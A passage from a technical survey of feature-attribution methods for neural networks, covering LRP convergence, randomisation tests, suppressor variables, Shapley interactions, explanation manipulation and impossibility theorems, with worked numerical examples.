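With M, the gap between the two scores shrinks to a fifth of its size at every layer, so after three layers the explanations of the two outputs are almost identical. With negative shares, the gap doubles at every layer, so the explanations diverge. The scores also become much larger than the output divided among them, which is one source of the noise in LRP-0 maps.

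The product of many copies of M approaches a rank-one matrix, whose columns are all multiples of a single column. The result at the bottom of such a matrix has the same proportions whatever relevance enters at the top. Sixt and colleagues prove that this happens for any sequence of non-negative matrices that converges to a limit, unless the limit has a column of zeros or two columns at right angles. Each column of the product is a non-negative mixture of the columns of the first matrix, so it lies in the cone between them. Every further matrix mixes the columns again and narrows the cone. The exception for right angles covers networks made of unconnected parts, because columns from different parts never mix.

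If every weight in a network were positive, this would not be an error, because the outputs would respond to the inputs in almost the same way. Real networks also have negative weights, which make their outputs respond differently, but the z+ rule ignores these weights.

Sixt and colleagues measured the effect by propagating two random sets of relevance from the same layer to the input and computing the cosine similarity between the results (1 means identical proportions). They used 200 images for each of three networks, a six-layer network and the much larger VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Among the methods that modify the backward pass, all but LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached at least 0.99. Even in the six-layer network, the median similarity for z+ was above 0.999999. In VGG-16, the z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture were almost indistinguishable.

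DeepLIFT avoids the problem because its rule lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

Their theorem and experiments can be applied to the measures in earlier sections:

| Measure | Does it converge? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| z+ (α = 1, β = 0) | yes | no negative shares |
| LRP-αβ with α = 2, β = 1 | yes, in the experiments | the negative shares are too weak to prevent it |
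| LRP-αβ with α = 5, β = 4 | less in VGG-16, considerably in ResNet-50 | stronger negative shares, and noisier maps |
| LRP-γ | increasingly as γ grows | approaches z+ |
| LRP-0 | no | equals gradient × input for ReLU neurons |
| LRP-ε with a small ε | not by this theorem | close to LRP-0 |
| Absolute weight product | yes | drops every minus sign |
| Signed weight product | not by this theorem | keeps the minus signs |

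The w² and zB rules also have no negative shares, but people normally use them only at the input layer, so they add just one non-negative matrix to the product. Garson's algorithm uses non-negative shares too, so versions that extend it to many layers are vulnerable to the same problem.

Long products of absolute weight matrices tend to rank the features the same way for every output because they converge toward a rank-one matrix. If the network has only one output, the ranking hardly depends on the weights near that output. An MLP with one hidden layer is much less prone to this problem, since it multiplies only two matrices. Depth matters more in an MLP than in a convolutional network with the same number of layers, because fully connected layers mix relevance among all their neurons at once. Sixt and colleagues expect convolutional layers to converge more slowly for this reason.

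Combining LRP rules can help, but not always. With LRP-0 in the fully connected layers of VGG-16 and LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers below, the maps changed when the top weights were random, but mostly in the overall brightness of different regions. The detail within each region stayed the same. In ResNet-50, the combination didn't solve the problem.

Relevance aggregation uses α = 2 and β = 1, one of the settings that converged. Grisci and colleagues ran the randomisation tests on the three-class data. The feature rankings from trained and random networks had a correlation of 0.007, and those from networks trained on true and shuffled labels had a correlation of −0.011. They conclude that their method is sensitive to both the model and the data.

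These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the experiment randomised all the weights together, including those of the first layer, while convergence would hide only changes to the later layers. Randomising just the output layer would be the relevant check. Also, 995 of the 1,000 features in this dataset are irrelevant, and their order is probably close to arbitrary in any network. The rankings from two properly trained networks might therefore also have a correlation near zero, even if both put the same five features at the top.

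### What survives of the randomisation tests

A method can pass a randomisation test even if its scores don't reflect the network's computation. One that assigned a fresh random number to every feature would pass, because its scores would change completely each time it ran. Binder and colleagues made this point in a 2023 reply and argued that such tests shouldn't be used to rank attribution methods.

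Their other main argument is that a faithful map may legitimately stay similar when the upper layers are randomised, because the activations below those layers don't change. If one hidden neuron has an activation of 100 and the others have activations near 1, that neuron will probably dominate the output under almost any random weights, so the features that feed it should keep high scores. The signs of the scores should still change.

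The result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the tests with images containing more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained a separate network to identify each one. Both the gradient and Guided Backprop highlighted the object that determined the label, and both passed. In a photograph of one object, a method can highlight that object for both the trained network and the random one, so one can't tell whether the similarity is an error.

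These objections weaken the tests as a way of comparing methods. They matter less for the rank-one result, which is a theorem about the rules and doesn't depend on any measure of image similarity, and for the comparison of the cat and the spaniel, which uses no random weights. Large activations might make the two maps somewhat alike, but methods that don't converge gave clearly different maps for different outputs in the same network.

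The table for the example network supports the same conclusion. Its rows could also describe three outputs of one network. At A, a small increase in x1 leaves the first output unchanged, lowers the second and lowers the third even more. The z+ rule gives x1 twice the score of x2 for all three outputs, so its scores can't explain how the outputs differ. They may still help someone who only wants to know which features activated the hidden neurons.

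### Finding spurious cues

A map can be useful for finding faults even if it describes the whole computation poorly. As an example of "Clever Hans" behaviour, Samek and colleagues cite a competition-winning model that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the picture.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers an explanation for this mixed record. It argues that the maps from modified backward passes show the input information used in a decision, but that their values shouldn't be read as scores for the inputs. If so, a map could correctly highlight the copyright tag but show little about how much the tag contributed to "horse" compared with another class.

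Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) groups similar LRP maps, because looking through thousands of them by eye is impractical. A group of horse pictures with all their relevance in one corner would suggest that the network used a separate strategy for them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy under difficult conditions, using synthetic and real image datasets with strong planted spurious cues, little training data, and very few images that broke the pattern.

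Most methods for correcting a network need to know which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender ran those methods once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. They report that SpRAy performed poorly when the features were complex and when very few images broke the link between cue and class. The second condition is a serious limit, because a network is most likely to adopt a cue that almost always accompanies its class.

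They also found that explanation-based correction methods generally did better than the others. This supports relevance maps only indirectly, because the most consistent method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, instead generates minimally altered images that change the network's decision and adds them to the training data.

Grisci and colleagues trained networks on tabular data to predict the mathematics scores of more than 13,000 candidates in Brazil's national school exam from personal, educational and social information. The candidate's natural sciences score, which they had left in partly as a check, had the highest relevance (0.97), followed by gender (0.66). They treat the high relevance of gender as a possible case of machine bias.

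The finding is worth following up for several reasons. Three answers to a background questionnaire scored nearly as high as gender (0.65, 0.63 and 0.58). The scores are averages of absolute values, so they don't show whether the network raised or lowered its predictions for girls. The networks also predicted less accurately than a decision tree (a mean squared error of 8,393 compared with 6,631), so better networks might rely less on gender.

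Tabular data make it easy to follow up by changing only the gender entry for each candidate and recording how much the predicted score changes. If the predictions barely change, the relevance score was a false alarm, at least for gender by itself. The same check is worth running on sensitive features with low relevance scores, since a method that misses part of the computation can also miss a bias.

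## What can correct scores still hide about a decision?

A score can be correct by its own definition and still omit information someone needs. Giving each feature a single number loses some of that information. The rest is about the data, and a network's weights don't show how its features arose or how they vary together.

### Features that act together

These networks all output 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), and they have the same Shapley values at (1, 1) with a zero baseline:

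| Network | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | 0 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| (x1 + x2) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) | 1 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | −1 |

Suppose the output is the chance of getting a loan, x1 stands for a steady job and x2 for a guarantor. If an applicant with both lost the guarantor, they would lose their whole chance under ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), half of it under the average, and none of it under the saturated network in the last row. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT also give (0.5, 0.5) in all three cases. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) note in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that Shapley values reduce what happens on all 2^d subsets of features to one value per feature, so some information must be lost.

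The interaction column recovers it. The score is f(both) − f(x1 only) − f(x2 only) + f(neither), which is the joint removal effect that Xiong and colleagues measured for pairs of neurons, applied here to features.

A positive score means that the features need each other, and a negative one means that they can replace each other. With more features, the Shapley interaction index averages this quantity over the sets S of other features that might already be present:

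I_ij = sum over all sets S without i and j of [ |S|!·(d − |S| − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] × [ f(S, i and j) − f(S and i) − f(S and j) + f(S) ]

Unlike Neural Interaction Detection, which scores interactions from the weights, the index describes a single prediction.

For the 13-feature housing network, the 8,192 forward passes that give exact Shapley values also supply every output the index needs. Interpreting the result is harder. Thirteen features form 78 pairs and 286 triples, and a hundred form 4,950 pairs. A complete account needs a term for every group of features. For the housing network, that account would have 8,191 terms and be hardly simpler than the network itself.

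Interaction scores also depend on the baseline. In the example network, the interaction between x1 and x2 at A is 2 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 1 when measured from the baseline (0, 0), but 2 − 4 − 2 + 3 = −1 when measured from B.

Scoring groups of features takes less computation. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for grouped scores. For ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), a grouped explanation could give a score of 1 to the pair and no score to either feature alone. Someone still has to choose the groups or train a model to find them.

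### Features that only remove noise

Suppose one sensor records a signal mixed with noise, and another records only the noise:

x1 = signal + noise

x2 = noise

y = x1 − x2

Subtracting x2 from x1 recovers the signal exactly. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, then x1 is 4, x2 is 3 and the output is 1. The function is linear, so gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP-0, occlusion and Shapley values with a zero baseline all give x1 a contribution of 4 and x2 a contribution of −3, even though x2 alone contains no information about the signal.

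This makes x2 a suppressor variable. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading, so age gets a score even though it is unrelated to the disease.

The suppressor's weight can be larger than that of the informative feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a classifier whose target is 1 or −1. Feature x1 is the target plus noise with standard deviation s1, x2 is noise with standard deviation s2, and the two noises have correlation c. In the best possible classifier,

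weight of x2 = −c × (s1 / s2) × weight of x1

With c = 0.8, s1 = 2 and s2 = 1, the weight of x2 is 1.6 times that of x1. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation before training would reduce the ratio only to about 0.72.

A deletion test won't reveal this problem. Setting x2 to zero in the sensor example changes the output from 1 to 4, a large error, so the test confirms that x2 matters. Wilming and colleagues derive the same result for pixel flipping in their model. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier benchmark, found that many popular methods did poorly when importance was defined as a statistical dependence between the feature and the target.

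### Is a score for a suppressor an error?

Haufe and colleagues think such scores mislead people in nearly every use. They propose that a method should give a feature a nonzero score only if the feature is statistically associated with the target, a requirement they call the statistical association property. The gradient, LRP, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all lack this property.

A doctor who sees a high score for a feature unrelated to the disease may reject a good model, and a scientist who sees such a score may announce a link that doesn't exist. The problem also affects the search for "Clever Hans" behaviour, where a network relies on a shortcut. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a network may give weight to a watermark to subtract it from the picture. That wouldn't be a shortcut, and the network might do just as well on pictures without the watermark. Likewise, the high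 relevance of gender in the Brazilian exam networks could partly reflect a correction to some other feature.

The opposing view is that the scores describe the network, and the network does use x2. Whether x2 affects the output depends on what we change:

| Change | x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| The noise itself rises by 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Only the recorded value of x2 rises by 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
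| The second sensor fails and reads 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

When Haufe and colleagues say the model is unaffected by changes in the suppressor, they mean the second row. An engineer responsible for the sensors cares about the last row, and a score of zero for x2 would hide the risk.

The statistical association property also rules out some scores that nearly everyone would call correct. In the exclusive-or data that Grisci and colleagues used, neither relevant feature is associated with the target by itself. A method with the property would have to score both features zero, although together they completely determine the target. *cc-Shapley* (2026), which is concerned with suppressors, acknowledges that variables together can carry information that none of them carries alone. The property is therefore a reasonable requirement for claims about how single features relate to the world, but not for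 every claim that a network uses a feature.

Several authors have concluded that both kinds of explanation are legitimate. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found that one version of the Shapley value worked better for credit risk and another for biological discovery. In *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) treat explanations of the model alone and explanations that also include the dependencies in the data as answers for different users. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know which ones the model uses, but they say that no single explanation can serve the developer, the regulator and the physician.

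### Attempts to define the question

Switching to the conditional Shapley value doesn't solve the suppressor problem. Suppose the signal and the noise are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. If we know only that x1 = 4, our best guess for the signal is 4 × 1/(1 + 9) = 0.4. If we know only x2, our best guess is 0. Averaging over the two orders gives x1 a score of 0.7 and x2 a score of 0.3. The suppressor's score has changed from −3 to 0.3, but it still isn't zero.

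It gets one because x1 is a collider, a variable with more than one cause. The signal and the noise are unrelated until we know x1. Once we know that they add up to 4, learning that the noise is 3 tells us that the signal is 1. *cc-Shapley* argues that suppression and this collider bias are the same phenomenon, and that measuring a feature's importance therefore requires knowing the causes behind the data.

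*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the usual axioms. Its method satisfies four of them, including sensitivity and implementation invariance, but according to the paper they are too weak to determine whether a score respects causal relations. The paper also requires a feature's score to include effects that depend on the variables the feature influences, and to exclude effects the feature merely inherits from others.

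A simpler remedy, known as the pattern, replaces each weight in a linear model with the covariance between the feature and the output. In the sensor example, the output is the signal, so x1 gets a nonzero score and x2 gets zero. Haufe and colleagues report extensions for nonlinear models called PatternGAM and PatternLocal. However, the pattern measures how features vary with the output in the data, so if a network used x1 and ignored an exact copy of it, both would get the same score.

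*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares explanations to statistics such as a mean or a correlation. Both summarise something complicated, and both need a stated interpretation before anyone can use them. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to find out what users need to know, define it formally, design a method, and then check the method by proof and on data with known answers. This seems sensible, but somebody still has to choose the definition, and the suppressor dispute shows how much depends on that choice.

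### Networks that agree but use different features

Suppose x2 always equals x1 in the data. Every function of the form

y = x1 + t·(x1 − x2)

then gives the same output for every case, whatever the number t. At (1, 1), the contributions are 1 + t and −t. They are (1, 0) for t = 0, (0, 1) for t = −1 and (11, −10) for t = 10. A penalty on large weights would favour an even split, but nothing in the data does. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) proves a general version of this for interventions on a network's hidden activations. If the observations leave some direction unexplored, the same observations are compatible with any attribution whatsoever for a change in that direction.

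Real features are rarely identical, but strong correlation is enough to make rankings unstable. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of correlated features can at once be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining, and avoid ties. Their argument is that if retraining can produce two good models that rank a pair of features in opposite orders, no fixed ranking can match both. They report that retraining gradient-boosted decision trees with a new random seed changed SHAP rankings on 68% of 77 public datasets. The argument also applies to MLPs, although the 68% figure, which comes from a preprint about tree models, may not carry over.

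They propose averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when the order isn't clear. The average is useful for learning about the data, but less so for an applicant rejected by one particular network, since it may not match the scores from any network in the group. Choices made before training can also affect explanations. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) found that classifiers built with different measures of distance between data points could perform similarly yet have explanations that weren't interchangeable.

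Sometimes the dependence runs in one direction only, as when exact age determines age group but not the reverse. *RelShap* (2026) uses an example in which x1 is a whole number from 1 to 8, each equally likely, and x2 is half of x1, rounded up. Its method fills in x2 when it knows x1, but treats x1 as unrelated when it knows only x2. At (8, 4), the Shapley scores for x1 and x2 are:

| Network | Interventional | Conditional | RelShap |
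|---|---|---|---|
| y = x1 | (3.5, 0) | (2, 1.5) | (3.5, 0) |
| y = x2 | (0, 1.5) | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.75) |

Only the interventional scores always give zero to the feature that the network ignores. The others partly describe the relation between the features.

The interventional version has its own blind spot, however. Take a dataset with four equally common cases and a network that computes y = x1·(1 − 4·|x2|) for every combination of the values −1, 0 and 1. (A ReLU network can match any finite table of values.)

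| Case | Output | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output equals x1 in every real case, yet x1's SHAP score is always zero and x2 receives the entire attribution. SHAP combines x1 = 1 with values of x2 that never occur alongside it, where the output is −3. As a result, at (1, 0), x1 lowers the average output by 1 when it enters first and raises it by 1 when it enters last, and these effects average to zero.

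Bhattacharjee and colleagues found this kind of failure using data arranged in a ring. It matters because scientists often discard features with a small average score. They suggest shuffling each column of the data separately, calculating scores for the shuffled rows, and averaging the absolute values. In the example, this raises the score of x1 from 0 to 0.5. They prove that if a feature scores zero on every combination the shuffling can produce, it does not affect the output for any of them. The test is conservative, since it can keep a feature that matters only for combinations that never occur.

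### Changing the explanation without changing the output

Scores can also differ greatly between inputs that look the same and get nearly the same output. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely noticeable changes to images that caused the heat map to resemble one for an unrelated picture. The predicted class didn't change, and the network's outputs stayed nearly constant. This worked on several image classifiers and for six explanation methods, including the gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP with the z+ rule. As the rank-one result predicts, maps from the z+ rule may barely depend on the choice of output, but they still depend on the input.

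In the example network, the inputs (1.01, 1) and (0.99, 1.01) are close together and both give an output of 2. But the gate of h2 is open at one and closed at the other, so gradient × input changes from (0, 2) to (0.99, 1.01). The inputs with an output of 2 form a line with a corner at (1, 1). The gradient is perpendicular to this line, so it changes direction abruptly at the corner.

With many features, the line becomes a surface, and its curvature determines how fast the gradient can turn. Dombrowski and colleagues prove a bound for networks that use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU:

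softplus(z) = (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βz))

The direction of the gradient can change by at most β × C × the distance travelled along the surface, where C depends on the weights. A large β makes softplus almost identical to ReLU, and a small β rounds off the corners.

They therefore suggest keeping the trained network for predictions but replacing ReLU with softplus when calculating the explanation. With β = 1, the gradients at the two inputs above are about (0.38, 1.38) and (0.39, 1.38), so the jump almost disappears. In their experiments, smoothing recovered maps close to the originals, and manipulating the smoothed maps was much harder, though not impossible. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 times as many passes.

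Smoothing reduces faithfulness, since neither smoothed gradient is the network's real gradient at either input. Higgs and colleagues object to robustness tests on similar grounds. The smoothed version is probably still the better choice in an audit where someone may have tampered with the input.

Invisible changes are harder to make to an MLP's dozen input features than to an image with thousands of pixels. But the people who supply an explanation can also manipulate it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier work that disguised an unfair model by controlling its behaviour on unrealistic inputs, the same gap that gave x1 a score of zero above. Haufe and colleagues add that when methods disagree, a provider can pick the explanation it prefers.

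### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether someone who sees only a feature's score can tell how the network behaves when that feature changes. Their theorem covers methods that satisfy both the completeness axiom and linearity, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. When the output is a sum of one-feature functions, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get from its own function alone.

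The theorem also makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary over some interval around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the part of that interval we are asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this.

Under these conditions, no test based on the score alone is guaranteed to do better than random guessing at distinguishing two kinds of model behaviour near the input. If a test recognises one kind at least 90% of the time, it classifies some models of the other kind correctly at most 10% of the time.

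A single feature is enough to see why. Compare these functions at x = 2 with a baseline of 0:

rising(x) = ReLU(x)

falling(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1.5)

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input, so every complete method gives x a score of 2. But a small increase in x from the input raises one output and lowers the other. The general proof uses the same idea with more features. We fix the function's behaviour near the input, then adjust the function further away to give the score any value we choose.

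Later authors sometimes overstate the result. Caraker and colleagues describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, although Integrated Gradients has both. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem is about what someone can infer from the scores, and it leaves several things untouched:

- The score of 2 is still a correct contribution, since both functions rise by 2 between the baseline and the input.
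- For simple enough models, the scores are informative. In a linear model, they identify the effect of each feature exactly.
- The gradient isn't complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it detects sensitivity to small enough changes perfectly.
- LRP isn't complete in their sense when a network has biases. LRP-0 gives x scores of 2 and −4 in the two functions, with a further 6 going to the bias in the falling one.

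A worst case may not be typical, so they also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. One task was to decide whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. The other was to decide whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, meaning it varied more than it did for 80% of other features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, where the models were small ReLU networks, but every method was close to guessing on images.

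The main results use changes of up to 10% of a feature's range, which favours methods that describe the function near the input. They are evidence against using SHAP to advise a rejected applicant on what to change, but not evidence that SHAP fails at dividing the difference from a typical prediction among the features.

### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the network to solve it. For example, one can check whether a higher income would help an applicant by entering a higher income and looking at the output.

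They work out how many runs it takes to find out whether an output responds to a feature. Suppose the output never changes faster than L times the change in the feature, and we want to detect a response of at least ε somewhere in a range of length δ. If the output has moved by ε at some point, it must already have moved by some amount everywhere within ε/L of that point. A randomly chosen value therefore reveals the response with probability 2ε/(Lδ), and n values reveal it with probability

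1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs find the response 92% of the time. For L = 100 and the same ε and δ, reaching 90% takes about 575 runs. The absolute weight product gives a safe value for L, but it is often larger than necessary.

The number of runs grows exponentially when several features may change together. Bilodeau and colleagues give about 20,000 runs for ten features, under the same conditions as the five-run example. A small MLP can complete that many quickly. A picture with thousands of pixels has too many combinations to search, so one has to ask a narrower question.

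Applicants and outside auditors often can't run the network. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) studies what such a person learns from an explanation. It starts with every function the model could be, given its prediction, and keeps only those that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex than the starting set, with complexity measured by how well a set's functions can fit random noise.

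By this definition, a gradient isn't informative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the function can do almost anything a short distance away. SHAP isn't informative if the model could be any decision tree. Both can become informative under stronger assumptions, for example that the function has low gradients and curvature or that the tree is shallow. A developer can also help by guaranteeing that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

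Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations give outsiders no tangible information about a complex model, and they doubt that such explanations would satisfy the European Union's AI Act. Their standard is strict, since it requires an explanation to be informative without any knowledge of how people usually train such models. The conclusion applies less to a developer, who has the weights and can check the network's behaviour near any input. For an outsider, a score of 2 for income would be more informative if it came with a statement the developer can verify, such as "raising income by up to 10% never lowers the output".
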